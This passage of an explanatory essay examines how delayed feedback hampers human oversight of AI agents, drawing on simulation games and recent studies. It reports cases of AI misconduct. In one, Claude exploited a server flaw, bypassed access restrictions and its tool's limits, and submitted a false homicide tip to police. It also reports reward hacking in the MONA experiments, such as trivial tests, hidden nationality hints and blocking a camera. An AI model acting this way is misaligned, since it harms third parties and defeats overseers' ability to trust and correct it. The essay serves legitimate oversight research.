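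The study provides little evidence about whether the people supervising the agent learned anything. Developers who stopped using Cursor may have correctly concluded that it did more harm than good, or they may have blamed it for problems that came from their older code. The project's history would look the same in both cases. To tell them apart, researchers would have to ask reviewers what they expect when they approve a change, show them later what it led to, and check whether their forecasts improve.

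### Agents that build on their own code

In a real project, people and agents change the same code, so it is hard to know who caused a problem. In *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), only agents change the code. They work on 36 programming problems with three to eight rounds each, 196 rounds in total. In every round, the agent gets a new specification and the code it has written so far, but no record of its earlier conversation.

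One problem begins with a tool that searches Python files. The second round adds two more programming languages, and the fifth adds another three. An agent can pass the first round with a program that handles only Python, then have to rewrite much of it in the second. The shortcut creates no extra work until someone asks for another language. In Brehmer's terms, this delay is dead time, and nobody can know its length in advance because it depends on future requests.

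The agents never saw the tests that Orlanski and colleagues used to check their work. GPT-5.5, the most successful of the 15 models, achieved these results:

| What had to work | Share of the 196 rounds | Number of rounds |
|---|---|---|
| The functions that the specification described or showed | 67% | 131 |
| Everything new in that round, including unusual cases and error handling | 28% | 55 |
| Everything new and everything from earlier rounds | 15% | 29 |

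A reviewer who tried only the functions in the specification would have approved 131 rounds, and 102 of those contained a fault. In 26 rounds, all the new work was correct but something from an earlier round failed. The agent may have left an old fault in place or broken something that used to work, and the score alone doesn't show which. No model completed any of the 36 problems without a failure.

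Orlanski and colleagues also measured how far the code's complexity was concentrated in a few difficult functions, which they call structural erosion. They first give each function a weight,

weight = P × √(lines of code),

where P is the number of independent paths through the function. Erosion is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with more than ten paths. Suppose a program has two functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each, and one with 12 paths and 100 lines. The small functions each weigh 20 and the large one weighs 120, so erosion is 120/160, or 0.75. If a developer splits the large function into three with 4 paths each, erosion drops to zero, even though the program does the same thing.

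Erosion rose in 77 percent of the agents' runs. In one run, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight rounds. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code, compared with 0.34 in 473 open-source projects, where it rose in 53 percent of cases. Orlanski and colleagues calculate that the agents' code eroded five times as fast per step as the open-source code, but a step for an agent is a whole new set of requirements, while a step for the open-source projects is the interval between two randomly sampled commits.

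Telling the agents to avoid common forms of clutter helped mostly at the start. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, but the share of rounds in which everything worked also fell, from 15 to 9 percent. With most models the code continued to deteriorate at about the same rate, so the instruction reduced the initial clutter but did little to increase its later removal. Every round required new features and none was set aside for cleanup, so the benchmark doesn't show how well agents would simplify their code if that were the task.

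Orlanski and colleagues also cite EvoClaw, a 2026 benchmark in which pass rates fell from 80 to 38 percent when agents' work was chained across 98 milestones. The agents in *SlopCodeBench* are no longer the newest, so current ones may do better. More important for oversight, nobody reviewed the code between rounds. The results show what a reviewer would have to notice, but not how often people notice it or how much longer a human developer would need to change the eroded code.

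### Feeling faster while working more slowly

People can misjudge the effect of AI even when they finish the work the same day. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced developers and 246 tasks from their own open-source projects. The developers could finish most tasks in an hour or two. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI.

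Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI (plausible range 2 to 39 percent), but the developers thought AI had made them 20 percent faster. On average, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 100 minutes without it, but the developers would have guessed that it would take about 149 minutes without AI.

The developers were estimating time they had just spent, so long delays and accumulation can't explain this error. They had no comparison because nobody did the same task twice. Hsiao pointed out that outcome feedback also lacks a comparison, and anyone reviewing an agent's work faces this problem in addition to any delay.

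The slowdown itself is now mainly of historical interest. METR (2026) reported on a second experiment, which began in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 who returned for the second experiment | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new participants | −4% | −15% to +9% |

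Both later ranges include zero, but METR believes the real benefit was probably larger. Between 30 and 50 percent of developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and others declined to take part. One developer completed none of the tasks where AI was not allowed. Some developers also used several agents at once or did unrelated work while an agent was running, which made the time spent on a task hard to measure.

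Even so, developers seem to have had some idea of where AI would help, which does not mean they knew how much. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the second experiment, estimated a gain of 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6 percent overall. The ten developers who took part in both experiments might have shown whether people's estimates improve with experience, but METR's update reports only how long their tasks took.

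### The false tip in Philadelphia

People often find problems in code because they have to work with it again, but they may have no reason to return to a form that an agent submitted on a stranger's website.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) describes four kinds of action by Claude. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of its own browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact".

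In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to make up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, it filled in the tip form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message, in which the model claimed to "recall seeing someone matching the description" near the scene. The page contained no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

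The people who could have caught the tip learned about it in this order:

| Date in 2026 | Days since the tip | What happened | Who knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 18 | 0 | Claude submitted the tip. Anthropic's test logs recorded it, and the police website marked it as spam. | Nobody |
| September 28 | 72 | Anthropic found the tip in its logs. | Anthropic |
| October 7 | 81 | Anthropic told the police, who then found the tip in their own records. | Anthropic and the police |
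| October 9 | 83 | Anthropic published its report. | The public |

Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) gives the date of discovery, and Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) gives the police account. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

This was an information delay. The tip reached the website at once, and the evidence was in Anthropic's logs from the first day. Faster checking could have shortened the 72 days before discovery, and faster reporting could have shortened the nine days after it. Neither would help a reviewer whose approved code causes trouble only when someone requests a new feature, because there is no trouble to find until then.

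Whoever checked the logs had to ask whether the message was true and whether a real police department would receive it. Checking sooner, but only for task completion, would not have been enough, because the model did carry out an example task on a web page, as it was supposed to.

A search can also miss an incident by leaving out the relevant records. In an assessment of earlier cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says it scanned about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. The scan left out a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic came across these in August while preparing material for METR, and found an incident from January in them.

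Unchecked records can build up the way complexity does, though a single false tip doesn't. If a hypothetical agent produces 1,000 transcripts a day and staff check 900, the backlog grows by 100 a day. After 72 days it reaches 7,200, and staff who check transcripts in order will be eight days behind. Anthropic's account does not establish that a backlog caused the delay in Philadelphia.

The outcome also depended on factors other than the model's decision. The task sent the model to random live pages, the instructions allowed it to use forms, no safeguard stopped the submission, and the website marked the tip as spam, which kept it from reaching investigators. If the website had forwarded the tip, detectives might have spent time on a false lead, even though the model would have done the same thing. An overseer who judges the action by its consequences would therefore underestimate how bad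 it was.

Anthropic responded by turning off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior. It is also changing how it trains its models. These are sensible precautions, but like the shop owner's advertisement and coupons, both are in effect at once. If no more false tips appear, that won't show whether the training worked, since models without internet access can't submit any. Anthropic could test the training separately by running the old and new models on copies of real websites, with the original instructions and forms that don't send submissions to anyone.

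## What the cases share and what they predict for overseers of AI agents

The staff who found Claude's false tip in Anthropic's logs, like a student running a factory in the beer game, learned what an earlier decision had led to only after many other decisions had followed it. Comparing such different cases helps to separate the difficulties that overseers of AI agents probably share from those specific to one game or one company.

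### Ten cases side by side

| Case | Delay | What accumulates | Other causes | Effect of own actions | Information shown | Practice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated forest fires | Dead time, time constants or late reports | Burning forest | Wind, second fires | Busy units can't fight another fire | Map of fires, no figures for delays | A few hours | Coped with time constants by rough rules, badly with other delays |
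| Beer game, played once | Three or four weeks, or more | Stock, backlog, orders on the way | Teammates' orders | Large orders leave suppliers short | Own stock and incoming orders | One game | Costs ten times the benchmark |
| Beer game with computer partners | Several weeks | Stock, backlog, orders on the way | Changes in demand | Milder, as partners stayed calm | Also the supply line and retail demand | 20 games | Costs fell by three-quarters |
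| Capital investment game | Wait for new capital | Capital, backlog | Orders from other industries | Orders add to demand | Everything but future orders | One game | Average score 31 times the optimum |
| Product launches | About a year to build capacity | Capacity, customers already served | Competitor, word of mouth | Price cuts use up the market sooner | Sales, orders and capacity | Five games | Profit rose from 13 to 63 percent of the benchmark's |
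| Department store problem | None | People in the store | Two flows | None | Both flows | One problem | 44 percent of an MIT class found the peak |
| Plants under pressure | Months or years | Wear, skipped maintenance | Effort and shortcuts | Pressure reduces maintenance | Output, but not shortcuts | Years | Managers blamed workers, though some plants recovered |
| Air traffic control | Seconds or minutes | Little | Few | Each instruction changes the next situation | Radar, record of instructions | Many decisions every shift | Controllers almost always keep aircraft apart |
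| Projects adopting a coding agent | Months | Code complexity | Growth of the code, other tools | Complex code slows later work | Each change | Varied | Two fast months, then lasting complexity |
| False tip to the police | 72 days until someone checked | Possibly unread logs | Instructions, missing safeguards | None known | Full logs | None | Found after 72 days |

Long delays are common among the failures, but people can fail without any delay, as in the department store problem. The failures more consistently involve something that built up without attracting attention, such as beer on order, skipped maintenance or complexity in code. Sterman displayed the orders on the way in the capital investment game, and Croson and Donohue explained customer demand, but neither change solved the problem.

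People who learned, such as Fu and Gonzalez's players, usually saw results quickly, repeated the task many times and worked with a stable system, as air traffic controllers do. Repetition alone was not enough for plant managers to learn. The cases differ in so many other ways that this comparison can only suggest which conditions matter.

An overseer of AI agents works under a mix of these conditions. Like an air traffic controller, the overseer may make dozens of decisions a day. But some of the results arrive as late as they do in a plant, and the developer may replace the agent's model before then.

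### 1,200 approvals with unknown results

Suppose an overseer approves 200 of an agent's changes every week, and a faulty change takes six weeks to cause a failure. The number of approvals that have yet to show their results is the weekly rate times the delay:

200 × 6 = 1,200.

These approvals correspond to the supply line in Sterman's beer game, which is the beer ordered but not yet delivered. An overseer who considers only this week's failures overlooks them, as most players overlooked much of the beer they had on order.

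Now suppose one change in ten contains a fault, so 20 failures appear every week. The overseer would tolerate 15. A thorough check always catches the fault. In every week with more than 15 failures, the overseer extends thorough checks to another quarter of the changes.

| Week | Failures this week | Share of changes checked thoroughly | Faults that get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 0% | 20 |
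| 1 | 20 | 25% | 15 |
| 2 | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| 3 | 20 | 75% | 5 |
| 4–6 | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| 7 | 15 | 100% | 0 |
| 8 | 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 100% | 0 |

The first increase, to 50 thorough checks a week, was enough. An overseer who remembered that its effect was delayed would have stopped there instead of going on to 200. The overseer may then make the opposite mistake, seeing no failures in week 10, deciding that the agent has become reliable, and stopping the checks. Failures will not reappear until week 16, when they return to the full 20 a week. By then, another 120 faults will have built up that have not yet caused failures.

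Replacing the model makes this harder. If the developer does so every three months, or 13 weeks, the overseer approves 2,600 changes by each model. The share whose results arrive while that model is still in use is

1 − d/L,

where d is the delay and L is the time the model is in use. Here it is 1 − 6/13, or 54 percent. The overseer sees the results of 1,400 approvals in time to apply them to the same model, and the other 1,200 arrive after it has gone. With a 13-week delay, the overseer would see none in time.

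Failures that appear in the new model's first six weeks come from changes the old model made. If the overseer has gone back to approving changes unchecked and the new model makes half as many faults, failures will stay at 20 a week for six weeks and then drop to 10. An overseer who attributes each week's failures to the model in use that week will see no improvement during those six weeks, and may tighten the checks again just before it appears. Labeling every change with its date and the model that made it would prevent this confusion.

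An overseer's knowledge of the code should still be useful with a new model, but knowledge of the old model's habits may not be. Even models with similar accuracy may need different amounts of checking. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76 percent reliability, one needed 39.2 percent human review and the other 29.6 percent. With 200 changes a week, that would be about 78 and 59 reviews.

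The example assumes that every fault takes exactly six weeks to appear. In practice, some faults cause a failure within minutes and others never cause one. This variation makes the pending results harder to count but does not eliminate them.

### Four predictions

The older cases suggest four mistakes to expect from overseers. In the table, "measured" means researchers have observed the mistake in people overseeing AI agents, "inferred" means related evidence from AI supports the prediction, and "untested" means only the older cases support it.

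| Prediction | Support from older cases | Evidence from AI | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overseers change their checks or instructions again before earlier corrections take effect | Beer game, capital investment game | None | Untested |
| Overseers give agents credit for early gains and overlook later costs | Plants under pressure, simulated service firm | Shoppers rated a chatbot's advice highly until they saw the result. Coding projects gained speed briefly, but nobody tracked what their overseers believed. | Inferred |
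| Overseers blame a recent action for a failure that an earlier one caused | Simulated learners with the wrong delay | In one agent system, a model found late mistakes far more often than early ones | Inferred |
| Overseers become confident without becoming accurate | Department store problem | People were sure of faulty work in short tasks | Measured, but not with late results |

One simulator could test all four predictions. Participants would supervise a simulated agent, decide how much of its work to check, and see failures immediately, two rounds later, or six rounds later. Researchers would plant each fault in work that participants approved at a known step, then ask them which approval had caused the failure and how sure they were. They could also make the agent save time in early rounds and lose more time in later ones, then ask participants for forecasts.

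The first prediction would be wrong if the amount of checking swung no more with a long delay than with none. The third would be wrong if participants were as likely to guess an approval before the true cause as one after it, adjusting for the number of approvals on each side. The researchers would also have to compare participants with a benchmark rule, as in the older experiments.

### Sure of faulty code

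Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six small Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but contained a fault. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

Participants fixed 10 of 36 hidden faults (28 percent) in the first three tasks. After seeing how their solutions had done, they fixed 18 of 35 (51 percent) in the next three. Their average confidence barely changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 on a five-point scale. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79 percent of the cases where they missed a fault.

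The improvement fits the older finding that people learn when results come quickly. But everyone saw the results, so there was no comparison group, and practice alone may explain part of the improvement. Vigilance may also fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults right after a task in which the checks had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. However, those 11 tasks came from only six people, and overall participants did no better after a visible failure than before one.

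People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better indicator of whether they had caught the fault than their confidence was. They rated their thoroughness at 4.14 and spent 10.8 minutes on the task when they caught the fault, compared with 3.49 and 5.8 minutes when they missed it. Stronger Python programmers caught more faults, but people with more experience of AI agents did not, which is some reason not to assume that experience with agents makes someone a good overseer.

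A better display can make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested a new display for reviewing a web-browsing agent's work. The twelve participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident in the agent's answer than people using the old display. People who accepted wrong answers often cited the agent's reasonable process as a reason.

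In the interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners tended to oversee the agent less as their confidence in it grew. That can be sensible if the confidence comes from checked results, but not if it comes only from approvals that haven't gone wrong yet. No one in these studies had to wait weeks for a result, so the studies don't show whether late feedback makes overconfidence worse.

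### Finding the step that went wrong

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured how hard it is to trace a failure within a single run. Three experts searched 184 logs from teams of AI agents that had failed at a task, looking in each for the decisive error, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. The work took 84 hours, about 27 minutes per log, and the experts were unsure of 15 to 30 percent of their answers. At that pace, tracing the 20 weekly failures in the approvals example would take about nine hours.

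Language models did badly at the same task. The best method for naming the responsible agent was right 53.5 percent of the time. The best method for finding the exact step was right 14.2 percent of the time, compared with 11.6 percent for random guessing, averaged in the same way. On the longest logs, with 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero.

Part of the problem was how the researchers asked. *DoVer* (2025) reports that numbering the steps and adding a short reminder of the experts' guidelines raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 6 to 24 percent. Missing information also matters. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a judging model on 220 failed runs. It found the right step in 17 percent of them when it saw only what the agents had written, in 30 percent when it also saw the system's setup and what each agent had received, and in 33 percent when it could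 rerun parts of the task.

In the runs from Magentic-One, one of the three systems, the judge found 8 percent of early decisive errors, 19 percent of those in the middle and 52 percent of late ones. This could be because the judge tends to blame recent steps or because early mistakes leave fainter traces. In the other two systems, the judge's accuracy hardly depended on when the error occurred.

In *TRAJDEBUG*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) counted an average of 7.6 mistakes per failed run in a sample of 50. The agents later repaired 62 percent of the mistakes that did not decide the outcome. An overseer who stops at the first visible mistake may therefore blame the failure on one that did no lasting harm.

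The end of a failed run is no better a place to look for the cause. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, found that 84 percent of failed software and computer-use runs ended on a step that looked correct. About 43 percent of failed runs had no single turning point, so their failures can't be traced to one step, just as the death of the fish in the lake can't be traced to one week's discharge.

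| Study | What the judge had to find | Best result for the exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Earliest mistake whose correction would have saved the run | 14% |
| Chen and colleagues | Step at which failure became inevitable | 33%, with reruns |
| Qi and colleagues | Earliest mistake responsible for the failure | 34% on average, 24% on coding runs of about 120 steps |
| Rahman and colleagues | First mistake in the run | 27% for software and 32% for computer use, among general models |

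These percentages don't show progress over time, because the studies used different runs and different definitions. If one agent invents a fact and a fact-checking agent lets it pass, Chen and colleagues count the fact-checking agent's step as the decisive one. Under other definitions, the first agent would be at fault. The studies didn't use the newest models as judges, so current models may do better.

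People looking at the same log often disagree too. In *DiLLS* (2026), 12 developers had 20 minutes to diagnose a failed run. Using raw logs, they reported an average of 2.25 failures, and half of the failures reported in a case were noticed by only one of the three people who studied it. With summaries arranged in layers, they reported an average of 3.67, and the share noticed by only one person fell to 17 percent. Confidence rose from 3.42 to 4.50 out of 5. The greater agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the answers were right, because the researchers compared them only with one another.

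### Rewarding a forecast instead of a result

When tracing a failure back to its cause is unreliable, developers could instead judge each step before its consequences arrive. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that does this, called myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA).

In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action that maximizes

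r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where r₀ is the reward for the current step, r₁ and r₂ are rewards for later steps, and γ is a discount factor. The agent can therefore learn to take an early step only because it makes later rewards easier to get. MONA trains it to maximize

r₀ + a₀,

where a₀ is the overseer's approval, a forecast of how useful the step will be for the rest of the task. Later rewards no longer affect the choice. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer recognizes as useful.

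MONA is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through a series of steps that its designers would not want. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Suppose thorough tests and trivial tests both score 0.9 for correctness, and the program passes 60 percent of the thorough tests but all of the trivial ones. Ordinary training without discounting adds the rewards from both steps, so thorough tests lead to a total of 0.9 + 0.6 = 1.5 and trivial tests to 0.9 + 1 = 1.9, which favors trivial tests. Under MONA, the reward for writing tests excludes the reward from the later step, so both kinds earn 0.9 and the model gains nothing by making its later work easier. If the overseer foresees that trivial tests will miss faults and gives them 0.5, the model will learn to write thorough ones.

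The results followed this pattern. The model with ordinary training scored higher on its own tests, but separate high-quality tests showed that it wrote worse programs. In a second experiment, a model summarized a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then used the summary to decide whether to approve the loan. The researchers had built the data so that using nationality would improve the model's score. Ordinary training taught the model to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary, while MONA did not.

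The third experiment was a simple grid game in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. The agent could score twice by blocking a camera and pushing in two boxes. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) confirmed from the published data that agents cheated this way 91.5 percent of the time after ordinary training and never after MONA.

MONA depends on keeping approval separate from the result. In the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues also tried approving each summary according to how well a fixed copy of the model decided from it. The summaries began hinting at nationality again, because those with such hints scored better. The researchers therefore warn against showing raters simulated outcomes, as RLHS does, because raters can then reward a harmful plan whose measured outcome looks good.

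MONA therefore relies entirely on the overseer's foresight, which the older experiments give reason to doubt. An overseer who ignores the supply line would see an empty storeroom in week 3 of the beer example and approve the order for 20 cases, and MONA would train the agent to place it. The overseer's foresight doesn't have to be perfect. In the grid game, agents could still do well with very noisy approval, but they had to plan further ahead themselves, which made cheating more likely.

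Overseers could study the results of past actions to improve their forecasts, and still score each new action before seeing its result. Heath tried something similar by training small models on examples of past behavior and using their predictions as approval. The best version never cheated, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9 percent of the time, compared to 99.9 percent with perfect foresight. It trained for 1,536 steps, while the original used about a million. An agent that has learned so little has had little chance to discover cheating, so this is weak evidence that learned approval is safe.

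MONA also doesn't address reward hacking within a single step, so an agent can still gain by making a bad step look good to the overseer. It may prevent agents from learning excellent strategies that nobody understands in advance. Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025, preferring better monitoring.

### Where overseers differ from beer game players

A beer game player chooses a quantity every week, whereas many overseers only accept or reject a piece of work, which leaves less room to overcorrect. But *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers also set limits in advance, plan jointly with the agent and watch it work. The prediction that overseers will overcorrect is weakest for a single approval and more plausible for limits, instructions and the amount of checking, because an overseer can keep adjusting these.

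The prediction that overseers will blame the latest action is weaker when they have full logs and can rerun earlier steps. A beer game player can't replay week 3 with a smaller order, but a developer can test old versions of a program. Suppose one of 1,200 changes introduced a fault. The developer tests the version halfway through, learns which half contains the change, and repeats the process on that half. Eleven tests are enough, because 2¹¹ is 2,048. When Zhang and colleagues had a model search logs by halves, the model had to guess which half contained the mistake, whereas the developer learns this from the test result.

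This works only if one change caused the failure and the developer can reproduce it. It won't identify the cause when hundreds of changes have each made the code slightly more complex. And nobody should submit a false tip to a real police website again to reproduce a failure.

Tests reveal some consequences earlier, so overseers are less likely to be misled by early gains. Tests also help agents notice their mistakes. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents overlooked their first mistake in 76 percent of cases but still solved the task 72 percent of the time, largely because failing tests exposed the problem. Computer-use agents noticed their mistakes more often, but they got less useful feedback and recovered in only 19 percent of cases.

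Tests do not weaken the prediction about confidence, and may strengthen it. Some developers in Dhanorkar's study treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct, and all the faults that participants missed in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues had passed the automatic checks.

Help from AI can also make overseers less likely to blame the wrong action. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model called Scout on runs with labeled mistakes, and it located the first mistake in a run better than much larger general models did. When Scout chose among several attempts at the same task, success on one set of computer tasks rose from 81.8 to 90.2 percent. But Scout evaluates only the steps within a run, not the effects of an approval six weeks later.

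Finally, many agents still work in short stretches. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a survey of 86 deployed systems in which 68 percent ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. Short runs give overseers more chances to correct an agent early and weaken the predictions that depend on long runs. But they don't shorten the wait for consequences outside the run, since an agent can submit a form or save a faulty change in one step.
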